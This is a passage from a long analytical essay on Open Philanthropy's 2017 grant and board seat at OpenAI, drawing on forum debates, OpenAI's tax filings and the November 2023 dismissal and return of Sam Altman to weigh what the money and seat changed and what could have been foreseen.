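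But part of the passage Shlegeris quoted was less helpful to his case, because the foundation had also written that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial "on its own". One reader took this to mean that Open Philanthropy thought it was good for OpenAI to grow or move faster, unless it was only being polite to a grantee. The partnership was the main argument for the grant, but the foundation does not seem to have seen the funding itself as a regrettable condition of getting the board seat.

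Shlegeris also challenged the claim that the grant had obviously failed to affect governance. After the board dismissed Altman, bettors on prediction markets gave a reasonable chance that he would not return. If he hadn't, Shlegeris argued, Fowler would not have called the effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler said this had moved him slightly, but replied that Open Philanthropy had been close to OpenAI and must have known much more than the average bettor.

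Both of them had a point. The betting odds in November 2023 show that the directors had real power, at least for a weekend, and that the outcome was uncertain. But the bettors were estimating whether Altman would return within days, not what a board seat was likely to achieve when the foundation acquired it in 2017.

Someone else in the discussion defended the broader strategy, writing that "having tried to play the inside game at labs looks pretty good" even in retrospect. They disagreed with some decisions because the money or people could have done more elsewhere. Greenblatt had been more enthusiastic about the grant itself before the crisis. In comments on Remmelt's *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), he called it quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant, judged by the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Four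 months later, two days after Altman's return, another user asked whether he still thought its effect had been positive.

### Karnofsky's own account

Karnofsky defended the grant at greater length in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published in January 2023 as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. They probably recorded it before FTX collapsed in November 2022, since Karnofsky named Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who wanted to do as much good as possible. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so he may have been judging the grant before he knew about ChatGPT's success or the board crisis.

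Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about the risk that a grant might do harm. Karnofsky said that the foundation wanted more upside than downside and was somewhat conservative about negative effects. He said it would be "irresponsible and uncooperative" to enter a field on a theory that a bit more homework would have shown to be wrong. For big decisions, the foundation therefore tried hard to understand the possible harms. If the benefits still seemed larger after a reasonable amount of work, it would generally go ahead and accept some unintended side effects.

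He then treated OpenAI's effect on the world and the grant's effect as separate questions. On OpenAI, he conceded that faster progress was bad, all else being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought the company had set some important precedents, and he guessed that it cared more about the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. Much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

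Karnofsky's middling grade for the grant is more modest than Greenblatt's praise, and he had an obvious interest in defending his own decision. The guess about a replacement company is also very hard to check. A less careful group might well have done similar work in OpenAI's place, but OpenAI's success may also have encouraged other groups to join the race.

Earlier in the interview, Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to do, nine of which could "fail embarrassingly" as long as the tenth succeeded enough to make up for them. Under this approach, known as hits-based giving, a single failure is weak evidence of bad judgement. It works best when a failed grant only wastes money. A failed grant to an AI company could also make the world more dangerous, and one large enough harm could outweigh the successes. Karnofsky's insistence on homework was meant for cases like this, but he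 did not explain in the interview what homework the foundation had done on OpenAI.

### Whether anyone could have protected the seat

Another commenter accepted the original bet but criticised what came afterwards. They wrote that $30 million had bought the safety community a board seat at what became the leading AGI company, whose unusual structure gave control to a nonprofit. "The thing that killed all value of this deal was losing the board seat", they argued, and they were surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep it. By their account, about half of the board had seemed to be on the side of AI safety at the start of 2023, and a year later nobody on it was.

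This view has an advantage over the general defence of the grant, because it can admit that the result was bad without blaming the decision in 2017. It also suggests some specific missed opportunities. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a permanent right to nominate a director instead of an arrangement that apparently lasted three years. It could have asked again in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit company. In 2023 the safety-minded directors could have pressed harder to fill the three empty seats with independent people. And in November they could have kept Altman in place while they built support, or held out for one of their seats in the settlement. (The author of the comment did not work through these possibilities, and allowed that a single seat might have been doomed anyway.)

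Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, thought there had been much less to protect. Gwern was replying to Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to these forums, in the thread under Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023). Wei Dai had asked whether effective altruists had played politics badly with Altman, or whether they "had a pretty weak hand throughout" and played it about as well as anyone could expect.

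"It was a pretty weak hand," Gwern replied. He disagreed with people who thought a competent board could easily have removed Altman, because Altman had created much of what the board was supposed to control. Altman had co-founded OpenAI and helped to fund it, designed the for-profit company and its provisions for board control, voted for all the directors, and interviewed everyone OpenAI hired. Gwern thought the puzzle was how effective altruists had ever acquired the power to dismiss Altman, and his answer was that Altman "gave it to them".

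Gwern believed that Altman was sincere when he designed a board that could dismiss him. OpenAI was running out of money in 2018 and 2019, and hardly anyone would have believed that it could be worth $90 billion a few years later, so it was easy to promise to give up control. Once OpenAI became that valuable, according to Gwern, Altman had "giver's remorse" and quietly began trying to take the power back. The directors were slow to suspect this because a man who wanted to dominate the board would have been unlikely to give it the power to dismiss him.

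An unnamed commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* supports part of this. The commenter had looked through communications from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, which suggests a close connection to the foundation. They recalled Altman extending a relaxed invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", rather than trying to sell a seat for badly needed money. They said that giving seats to major funders at such an early stage was normal and did not mean giving up much.

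If OpenAI had little need for the $30 million, the grant is less likely to have sped up AI, but Open Philanthropy was also in a poor position to demand much in return, such as a permanent board seat. This makes the grant hard to defend on both counts.

Wei Dai doubted that the directors had been helpless. He thought Altman might have changed his mind for one of two reasons. Altman might have distrusted his future self and set up the board as a restraint, or he might have shared power when that helped his status and taken it back when racing ahead helped it more. If the directors had considered these possibilities early, they could have asked for more safeguards, hired experts in corporate politics, watched Altman more closely and prepared for a fight. They could also have asked him to say publicly that he did not trust himself with so much power, so that the public would sympathise with them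 if they ever had to act. Wei Dai also suggested a policy allowing current and former employees to criticise the company, which might have helped the public understand why so many had left for Anthropic.

Several of these ideas would have cost little and none required owning a large share of the company, though they are much easier to think of after a crisis.

Other participants questioned Gwern's account of the history. Ryan Carey thought that Dario Amodei and others had probably helped design the corporate structure, though Gwern had seen no evidence of this in the coverage. Carey also denied that Altman had ever knowingly given "doomers" close to a board majority. He argued that they came near one only because two or three other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. Gwern answered that worried directors had often been close to a majority, but this depends on how one counts people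 such as Hoffman and Sutskever. Carey remembered Sutskever in about 2018 as excited about AGI and not very sensitive to safety concerns. Gwern had spoken to Sutskever at about the same time and had not found him dismissive of the dangers.

Linch, another forum user, thought it more than 50% likely that at least one of the three departed directors would have opposed removing Toner. That estimate makes the empty seats look more important than the expiry of Open Philanthropy's arrangement. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced on the day Altman returned, Gwern wrote that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. By Gwern's account, everyone on the board understood this, which was why they had been unable to agree on new members.

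The weak-hand view explains why nobody could guarantee the seat, but it doesn't show that every loss was unavoidable. Toner held Karnofsky's old seat for more than two years, and four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. By late 2023 the directors had some power, even if Altman had originally given it to them, and they could choose how and when to use it.

### Resignations or a blameless review

People argued as much about Fowler's demand that those who made the grant lose their influence as about his view of the grant. One participant went further and wanted everyone who had promoted working with AI companies to retire or be forced out. This person saw no need to blame anyone, since the decision-makers had their reasons, but thought that people who had chosen wrong should not remain leaders.

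Someone asked whether this meant that every leader whose decision turned out badly should step down. Such a rule would discourage gambles that are worth taking on average even though most fail. Another participant replied that the critics were demanding something narrower. In the critics' view, this participant said, the strategy had been obviously doomed, and followers had trusted their leaders to have good reasons that they could not share. On that reading, the leaders should lose respect and power for judging badly at the time, not simply for being unlucky.

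In a longer comment, one person argued that a foundation takes a risk when it rejects a proposal as well as when it funds one, but almost nobody hears about the good projects it turned down. If critics punish only the visible failures, funders will learn to choose safe projects over risky ones that might have done far more good. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy was already too cautious, although they would probably not have made the OpenAI grant themselves. They suggested treating a funder who had wasted money differently from one who had paid for something clearly likely to do harm. That distinction is sensible for AI grants, but people still disagree about which kind this grant was.

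Another participant found Fowler's post "uncomfortably scapegoat-y" and proposed a blameless review instead. They quoted Google's guidance on investigating technical failures, which borrows from medicine and aviation. Investigators assume that everyone meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had, then look for why that information was wrong or incomplete. People who do not fear punishment are more likely to tell the truth. Karnofsky and a few others have most of the important information about the grant, so investigators would probably learn little without their cooperation. The participant also warned that a field that dismissed its leaders after every mistake would always have inexperienced leaders.

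The critic replied that blameless reviews work inside organisations, where a manager can order one, see the documents and make changes afterwards. They asked who Karnofsky and Christiano, with all their influence, were supposed to answer to. They added that people can care about someone and still want to keep them away from certain decisions. For example, a talented researcher might be a poor negotiator against experienced opponents. The critic also thought talk of scapegoating was exaggerated, because the people concerned were too influential for a forum thread to remove them.

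Events since then support that last point. Christiano, one of the two people Fowler had named, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

By the end of the exchange, the defender of blameless reviews was suggesting a public apology, which might also put pressure on OpenAI. Another participant proposed judging leaders by how they had treated their critics. A leader who had called the grant a difficult decision and listened to objections could keep the job despite being wrong, but one who had used their influence to silence opponents could not. This is probably the fairest test anyone offered, because it does not require knowing what would have happened without the grant.

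### To whom Open Philanthropy answers

Effective altruists had no vote on how Open Philanthropy used Moskovitz and Tuna's money. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen wrote that he thought many effective altruists saw the foundation's leaders as partly accountable to them, and that the leaders would mostly disagree. It seemed to him that the foundation treated the relationship as a series of transactions. For example, it might give a community $20,000 if it expected more than $20,000 of value in return from members who went on to take particular jobs.

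If Gooen is right, the foundation's influence exceeded its responsibilities. Its support for OpenAI could affect where people worked and how they judged the company, but those people had no way to demand an explanation. The field also depended heavily on this one donor, so open criticism was risky for anyone who needed a grant. Some forum users claimed that groups that displeased the foundation gradually lost funding, but these accounts were second-hand and not specifically about the OpenAI grant.

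Open Philanthropy has sometimes admitted mistakes. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, regretted not having objected to a grant for the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford intended for events. He had considered only the risk to the foundation and missed the harm to "many people and organizations who had nothing to do with the decision". Critics wanted a similar admission about the OpenAI grant, but the summary Berger posted on the Effective Altruism Forum did not mention that grant. It did report that Karnofsky had stepped down from leading the foundation to work full-time on AI safety.

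Open Philanthropy had promised an in-depth review of the OpenAI grant at the end of its three years. It planned to assess whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of advanced AI, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. In July 2022, Magnuson reported in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* that he had searched the foundation's website and the forum without finding the review. No such review appears to have been published since.

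Magnuson noticed that the foundation had made no further grants to OpenAI and inferred that the answer to its questions had been no, though he called this speculation. Neel Nanda, another forum user, suggested instead that a further donation would have achieved much less, because OpenAI had created its for-profit company in 2019, two years into the grant, and could now raise money from investors. Open Philanthropy may also have carried out the review privately, as it had promised a review but had not explicitly promised to publish it.

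The unnamed commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky gave the closest thing to a later account from the funder's side. They wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. But they were unsure what they could legally share, and said it was hard to show what any one director had changed. Without more detail, neither Fowler nor the grant's defenders could compare what the foundation had expected in 2017 with what it had received.

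### What the disagreement depends on

After OpenAI announced new directors in March 2024, a reader of *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* asked what had gone wrong with effective altruism's involvement in the company. One person was not convinced that anything had, because nobody knew what would have happened otherwise or what success would have looked like. Another thought the answer depended on one's view of AI. People who expected larger versions of existing systems to produce AGI soon would see the mistake as making human extinction more likely, while others would see it as tying the whole movement's reputation to AI safety, which left that reputation open to the damage the board crisis caused.

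People with such different expectations may never agree about the grant, but answering two factual questions would narrow the dispute. One is what the grant changed. Fowler's case is strongest if the money or endorsement helped OpenAI move faster, and the defence is strongest if Karnofsky and Toner made the company safer than it would have been without them. The lost-seat view also depends on the seat having carried power that a more careful funder could have kept.

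The other question is what Open Philanthropy could have known in March 2017. If it could have foreseen that commercial pressure would overwhelm the nonprofit board, Fowler has good grounds to distrust the judgement of the people who recommended the grant, even if $30 million made little difference to OpenAI. Otherwise, the outcome alone is a poor reason to remove them.

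## What the money and the board seat changed

The $30 million could have sped OpenAI up, and Holden Karnofsky could have made it safer from his board seat, but either could have happened without the other. The evidence about the money is fairly good because OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had to file tax returns. There is very little evidence about the seat until November 2023, when Karnofsky's successor, Helen Toner, used it to help dismiss Sam Altman.

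### OpenAI's early finances

Forum users disagreed about whether the $30 million grant was large. One thought it trivial for a start-up. Another replied that OpenAI had spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its spending that year. That implies total spending of about $32 million, of which Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have been about a third. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* give a slightly lower total of $28.7 million, which makes the share 35 per cent.

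| Year | Donations | Nonprofit's spending | All donations to date | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | $11.2m | $13.8m | Before the grant |
| 2017 | $33.2m | $28.7m | $47.0m | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9m | $51.5m | $96.9m | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6m | $3.3m | $130.5m | Not comparable |

The nonprofit's spending collapsed in 2019 almost certainly because the work moved to the new for-profit company, OpenAI LP.

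By the end of 2019 donors had given $130.5 million, or 13 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced at its founding. The announced sum seems to have been partly for show. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), but Elon Musk told them by email to choose "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". Musk offered to cover whatever other donors did not. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, published during the trial, notes that he put his donations at $100 million in a 2023 post. Under oath he said he had given about $38 million, including office rent, Bloomberg Government reported. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied nearly a third of the money that did not come from Musk.

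OpenAI was also close to running out of money at the end of 2017. It had $6.5 million in cash, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a breakdown of the 2018 tax return. It had been spending about $2.4 million a month, and it owed $3 million to its officers, directors or key employees. The terms of Open Philanthropy's grant suggest that the first $10 million arrived in 2017. If so, OpenAI would have run out of cash that year without it, unless it had spent less or found another donor.

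Musk caused much of the funding shortage. Altman testified that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped after failing to get control of a planned for-profit company, The Mendocino Voice reported. Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in donations and raised just under half, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). The major donors included Hoffman's foundation, Amazon's cloud business, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, and Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation.

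Open Philanthropy's support may have been even more important to OpenAI in 2018 than the yearly figure suggests. *Schedule O*, an appendix to OpenAI's 2018 tax return, reports that an unnamed donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The sum matches the two remaining instalments of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, although the published terms would have spread them over two years. If it was the same money, the foundation supplied 40 per cent of the donations OpenAI received in 2018.

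The grant probably mattered less by 2019. The nonprofit ended that year with about $31 million in net assets, more than the whole grant, though some of that may have been its stake in the new company. OpenAI could also now sell shares to investors.

### Whether OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere

A donor can pay a third of an organisation's costs and still change little if someone else would have paid instead. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, made the fullest public argument that this was the case here. He made it in forum comments, after going through communications from 2016 and speaking to Karnofsky. The comments also appear in a collection of his forum posts.

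Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is hard to dispute, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant in March 2017. He thought that without the grant it would most likely have run short of money sooner, so it would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. Alternatively, its first backers might have given more. He hoped the foundation's involvement had slowed OpenAI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up at all.

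Another forum user replied that critics of the grant were imagining a world in which OpenAI still existed but had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, and that they thought it would have made slower progress.

The history gives Moskovitz some support, because OpenAI was moving towards raising money from investors with or without Open Philanthropy's money. According to a timeline published by OpenAI, the founders concluded in early 2017 that donations would not cover their computing costs. By that autumn, about six months after the grant, they were already negotiating over a for-profit company.

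But a for-profit company formed earlier might have been very different. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. When the others refused, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. OpenAI would have found it harder to turn him down with $10 million less. The grant may have helped Altman and his colleagues keep control, which neither side of the forum exchange mentioned.

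Moskovitz also pointed out that OpenAI had "up to $1B" in promised grants to draw on. The tax returns make this much less convincing, because only $47 million had arrived by the end of 2017 and OpenAI's biggest backer had just stopped paying.

Private investors were not an easy alternative either. Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, and Khosla has said that he sent his own investors a letter of apology, the only such letter in 20 years (Fortune, 2026). He told them he realised "how foolhardy this looks". OpenAI had more research to show by then than in early 2017. Still, Khosla did invest, so somebody might have taken the same gamble two years earlier for a larger share of the company.

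### Buying chances at a breakthrough

The second critic on the forum thought Moskovitz treated research money as more predictable than it was. OpenAI had to produce something impressive before Microsoft would invest $1 billion in 2019, and nobody could know in advance which experiments would work. If an expensive one failed, whether the researchers tried again might depend on how much money OpenAI had left.

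Moskovitz replied that OpenAI didn't need to impress anyone that much, only to make enough progress to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, and continue. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI laboratory that had almost no revenue for most of its existence, and had seen it raise money repeatedly. He wrote that it had needed a good story and some smaller milestones to do so.

The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn to show why the amount of money could matter. Suppose each $1 million buys one draw, and each draw has a 1 per cent chance of being the breakthrough that brings in the big investors. The chance of 30 failures in 30 draws is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, so a $30 million grant on its own buys about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success.

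If OpenAI already has money for other draws, the grant makes a difference only when all of those fail. With *m* other draws, it adds 0.99ᵐ × (1 − 0.99³⁰) to the chance of success:

| Other draws OpenAI can afford | Chance that they all fail | Added by 30 more draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 26 percentage points |
| 100 | 36.6% | 9.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.001 percentage points |

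The critic accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million. Tax returns show that donors gave OpenAI about $100 million by the end of 2019, apart from the grant, so the middle row is closest to what happened. The bottom row assumes OpenAI had received the whole $1 billion, in which case the grant would have made practically no difference.

The 9.5-point figure depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of success per draw, which the critic made up for the example. If each draw had a 0.1 per cent chance, the grant would add 2.7 points to the chance of success from the 100 other draws. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the grant would add almost nothing, because OpenAI would nearly always have succeeded without it. The figure also assumes that nobody would have replaced the money. If other donors had made up half of it, the grant would have added about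 4.4 points.

The model leaves out several things that matter at least as much. Researchers learn from failed experiments, so the draws aren't independent. Other laboratories, including Google's, were drawing from much the same urn and might have made the breakthrough a little later. The model covers only whether OpenAI ever succeeded, while most critics of the grant cared about how soon. It also leaves out the foundation's endorsement, which may have helped OpenAI recruit people whose work was worth more than the money.

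The money probably helped OpenAI move faster in 2017 and 2018, when donations were its only funding and a shortfall of a few million dollars was a serious problem. Moskovitz's scepticism relies too much on pledged money, most of which never arrived. But the grant probably affected AI progress as a whole much less than it affected OpenAI, because OpenAI had competitors and far larger sums soon followed. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant.

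### Karnofsky's four years as a director

The tax returns list Karnofsky as an unpaid director every year from 2017 to 2021. The 2017 return names only four other directors: Musk, Altman, Brockman and Chris Clark, the chief operating officer. A year later the board had eight voting members, so Karnofsky's share of the vote fell from a fifth to an eighth.

The 2018 tax return lists his work for the board as three hours a week. This may just be a standard entry, since the return lists the same figure for Musk, who left that February, and for other outside directors. It is also roughly what one would expect of someone who was supposed to visit the office once a week.

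There is hardly any public evidence of what Karnofsky did with his time on the board. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns, but did not mention any decision that came out differently. Another forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes, which the researcher could not describe because of a nondisclosure agreement. That may well be true, but the account is second-hand and comes from the organisation that recommended the grant.

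OpenAI's decisions in those years are better documented than Karnofsky's part in them. The most important was to create a for-profit company. Altman testified that after Musk resigned, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary and the sale of equity to investors. Karnofsky was one of those directors, so critics who think OpenAI went wrong when it turned to investors have reason to ask how he voted, but his vote is not public.

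Karnofsky's defenders can point to the company's capped returns, its duty to put the mission first and its limits on directors with a financial stake, which were the kind of protections a safety-minded director would want. Tasha McCauley testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", as Piedmont Exedra reported. But OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to want these protections, and no published document shows that he proposed or strengthened any of them.

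The founding of Anthropic is a small piece of evidence against Karnofsky's influence. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start it while Karnofsky was still a director. They knew him well and shared many of his worries about AI, but having him on the board was not enough to keep them at OpenAI.

Karnofsky may have done a lot of good on OpenAI's board without leaving any trace, for example by privately talking the chief executive out of a bad idea. It is also quite possible that OpenAI's leaders listened to him politely and then did what they had already intended to do. The evidence available to outsiders fits both possibilities about equally well.

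### Four votes out of six

The board seat's effect is easier to see in Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023, which needed all four of the votes it received, including Toner's.

Altman could still have been dismissed if Toner's seat had never existed. The board would have had five members, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have been a majority. Toner's vote was decisive only if the alternative was her voting against the motion or an ally of Altman holding her seat.

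If Toner's seat had been empty, though, the events leading up to the vote might have gone differently, because Altman's attempt to remove her helped turn other directors against him.

That attempt to remove a director also required four votes. Even with Brockman and Sutskever on his side, Altman would have had only three, so he needed D'Angelo or McCauley as well. If it had succeeded, he, Brockman and Sutskever would have been a majority of the remaining five directors.

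The 2017 grant led to Altman's dismissal only if OpenAI would otherwise have given the seat to someone who took his side. It might have, since most start-up boards are full of the founders' friends and investors. But OpenAI also appointed D'Angelo and McCauley, who both voted against him, and neither appointment has any known connection to the grant. Karnofsky, however, was on the board when they joined in 2018 and may have had some say in choosing them.

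The margin was just as thin after the dismissal. Once Sutskever changed sides on the Monday, the other three directors could outvote him only if they all agreed.

### Why the dismissal lasted only five days

The directors had complete legal authority over OpenAI's leadership and used it to appoint two chief executives in three days, but they could not make the company's 770 employees work for either one.

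When nearly all of a company's employees threaten to resign, the threat is usually hard to believe, because each of them risks losing a job while the others stay. Satya Nadella's offer to hire anyone who wanted to follow Altman removed most of that risk. Employees could keep working with Altman and their colleagues at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The board would have kept the nonprofit, its contracts and its name, but would have had hardly anyone left to run the business.

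Employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale, which valued the company at $86 billion and went ahead after Altman returned. The 2019 structure limited investors' power by giving them no vote, but it also gave employees a financial stake in the company's success. Investors didn't need a vote in November 2023, because employees wanted much the same outcome and could threaten to leave.

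In the abstract of *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, published in a Harvard law journal, Fan and Nguyen similarly wrote that combining a nonprofit and a for-profit company in the name of AI safety led to friction on the board and "a management coup". Altman's allies had called the dismissal itself a coup.

The directors' silence made this worse. Employees could see what they stood to lose, but the board gave them no reason to accept the loss. Even Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to resign unless the directors told him why they had acted. Moskovitz later cited Altman as an example of how hard it is to remove someone from power without "smoking guns". The board's case consisted largely of many small incidents, so it may not have had a smoking gun to show even if it had been willing to explain itself.

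Altman testified that he was willing to "run back into the burning building", but only if the old board left and its replacement "would work with me". Toner and McCauley therefore could not both reverse his dismissal and keep their seats.

Of these pressures, Nadella's offer probably did the most to make the board's position hopeless. Before it, the directors had reportedly agreed in principle on Saturday to resign, but on Sunday they were still able to reject Altman and appoint Shear. After the offer, employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

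The board had lost some of its power long before that weekend. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI at the start of 2023, when Toner and McCauley were both directors. Musk's expert David Schizer told the jury, again on assumed facts, that the nonprofit had given up significant value in that deal without properly evaluating what it got in return. If he is right, the safety-minded directors could have used their votes to protect their position while Altman still needed the board's approval for the deal he wanted, which would have been much less dramatic than dismissing him.

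### How close the board came

Not everyone who lived through that week thought Altman's return was inevitable. During the negotiations he texted Mira Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). Buck Shlegeris recalls that prediction markets gave Altman a reasonable chance of staying out, though his recollection is too vague to show how close the contest was.

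The settlement is firmer evidence that the directors still had some bargaining power, because they kept Altman and Brockman off the new board and made Altman accept an investigation.

However, if D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had kept Altman out by refusing to settle on the Tuesday, most of the staff would probably have joined him at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had any authority over their work. For people worried about AI safety, that could easily have been worse than what happened.

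For the dismissal to change how OpenAI developed AI, most of the employees had to stay and accept a new chief executive. By Monday night, with about 97 per cent of them threatening to leave, the board was far from achieving this. It was probably closest on the Friday, when Murati had agreed to take over and few employees had chosen a side. If the directors had secured her support beforehand, reassured the staff about the share sale and warned Microsoft, they might have had a real chance. They did none of these things, and Toner and McCauley lost their own seats as a result of voting to remove Altman.

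Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, told the jury in 2026 that she had been concerned about their replacements. She said the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

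## What could have been foreseen in 2017

By the time the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI had powerful investors and a staff with valuable shares to sell, but it had neither in March 2017. Judging the grant *ex post* means judging it by how things turned out, including these later developments. Judging it *ex ante* means asking whether it was a sensible choice given what Open Philanthropy knew at the time or could have found out with reasonable effort. The two judgements can differ because the outcome also depends on luck. Fowler's claim that failure was the default outcome is an ex ante claim, but he made it in 2024, when it was much easier to believe.

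Better evidence comes from 2017 itself, when the foundation published its reasons and several people publicly argued that it was making a mistake.

### The reasons for the grant

Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with an organisation that employed some of the best AI researchers and was openly trying to build transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It expected such organisations to affect how seriously other researchers took safety. It judged that only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, clearly qualified. It based this largely on the views of its technical advisors, two of whom worked at OpenAI.

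Open Philanthropy thought its spending on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Because it found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, it valued a close relationship with OpenAI, which would help it respond to events, over any particular line of research. It was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

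OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" with the foundation, though it still expected some disagreements. At its launch, OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas the foundation thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement, and it saw the different starting points as an advantage because they would lead to productive discussion.

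The forecast about OpenAI's importance was bold and turned out to be right. The published case has a serious gap, though, because it hardly considers how the grant might do harm. The expected value of a grant like this is roughly

*pB − qH − C*

where *p* is the chance that the partnership makes AI safer and *B* is the benefit if it does, *q* is the chance that the grant does harm and *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the good that the money could have done elsewhere. The foundation argued that *B* was very large and admitted that *p* was small. It gave no view of *q* or *H*. But its argument for a large *B* is also an argument for a large *H*. If OpenAI was going to have so much influence, then helping it grow, or making it look more trustworthy than it was, could do enormous damage. When *p* is small, even a small *q* can make the total negative.

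The foundation may have considered this privately. It wrote that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", and it had talked to safety organisations and other AI laboratories before deciding.

### The questions for later review

The foundation listed three questions to ask during the grant and a test for renewing it at the end. Few donors make such commitments publicly. The review was due in spring 2020, more than three years before the board crisis, so the answers from 2020 need to be kept separate from those from November 2023.

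| Question | Spring 2020 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the partnership changed what OpenAI did, or what the foundation thought? | No published example | Karnofsky's successor helped to dismiss Altman, for five days |
| Was OpenAI still a leading research group? | Yes; Microsoft had invested $1 billion | Yes |
| Did the foundation and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main risks? | Unclear; OpenAI's charter put its mission first, but it now had investors | Much less; the founders of Anthropic had left, and the board had split |
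| Was OpenAI a significant positive force for safety, or was the foundation helping it become one? | No published answer, and no further grant | Disputed |

Only the question about OpenAI's research has a clear answer, but it measures importance, and an organisation can be important while making the world more dangerous. The first question was easy to satisfy, because a change in the foundation's own thinking was enough. The foundation probably learned a great deal from four years on the board. But it had not said in advance how much influence would count as success, so even a full review might not have changed the views of critics or defenders.

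The foundation had judged the values of the leaders as a group, and Musk's quarrel with the other founders broke up that group within a year.

### Hoffman's objections and the replies

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would do harm whether or not its research was relevant to superintelligence. If the research was relevant, it gave DeepMind a close competitor, and a laboratory that fears a rival may skip safety checks it would stop to make if it had a comfortable lead. OpenAI would also create more rivals by publishing its results. If the research was not relevant, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from people working on the real problem.

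A second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), answered people who thought that $30 million, 3 per cent of the $1 billion promised to OpenAI, was a low price for a seat. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that someone who wanted to help with AI safety a year later would see the grant as a recommendation. If the other groups that Open Philanthropy funded had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, that person would take their silence for a consensus.

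One commenter objected that OpenAI had only pledges, so $30 million might be a large share of its available cash. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because the foundation would then be greatly expanding an organisation that increased the risk.

Christiano replied to the first post at length, speaking only for himself. He agreed that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment and that coordination generally gets harder as the number of groups grows. But he thought that one more group with good enough intentions was nearly as likely to help coordination as to harm it. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's position if he expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively. Leaving them alone and hoping for the best did not seem obviously safer to Christiano. He also expected access to computing hardware and researchers to matter much more in future than access to 2017's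 research results.

Other commenters thought Hoffman had misread the field. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups, so it made little sense to describe a race between two laboratories. Andrew Schreiber argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, especially in Asia. Jeffrey Ladish thought AI researchers would take safety more seriously if it came from an organisation that made real advances. On the other side, one commenter noted that Musk had still called for AI to be "democratised" at a recent conference, which gave some reason to doubt the foundation's belief that no clear disagreement remained.

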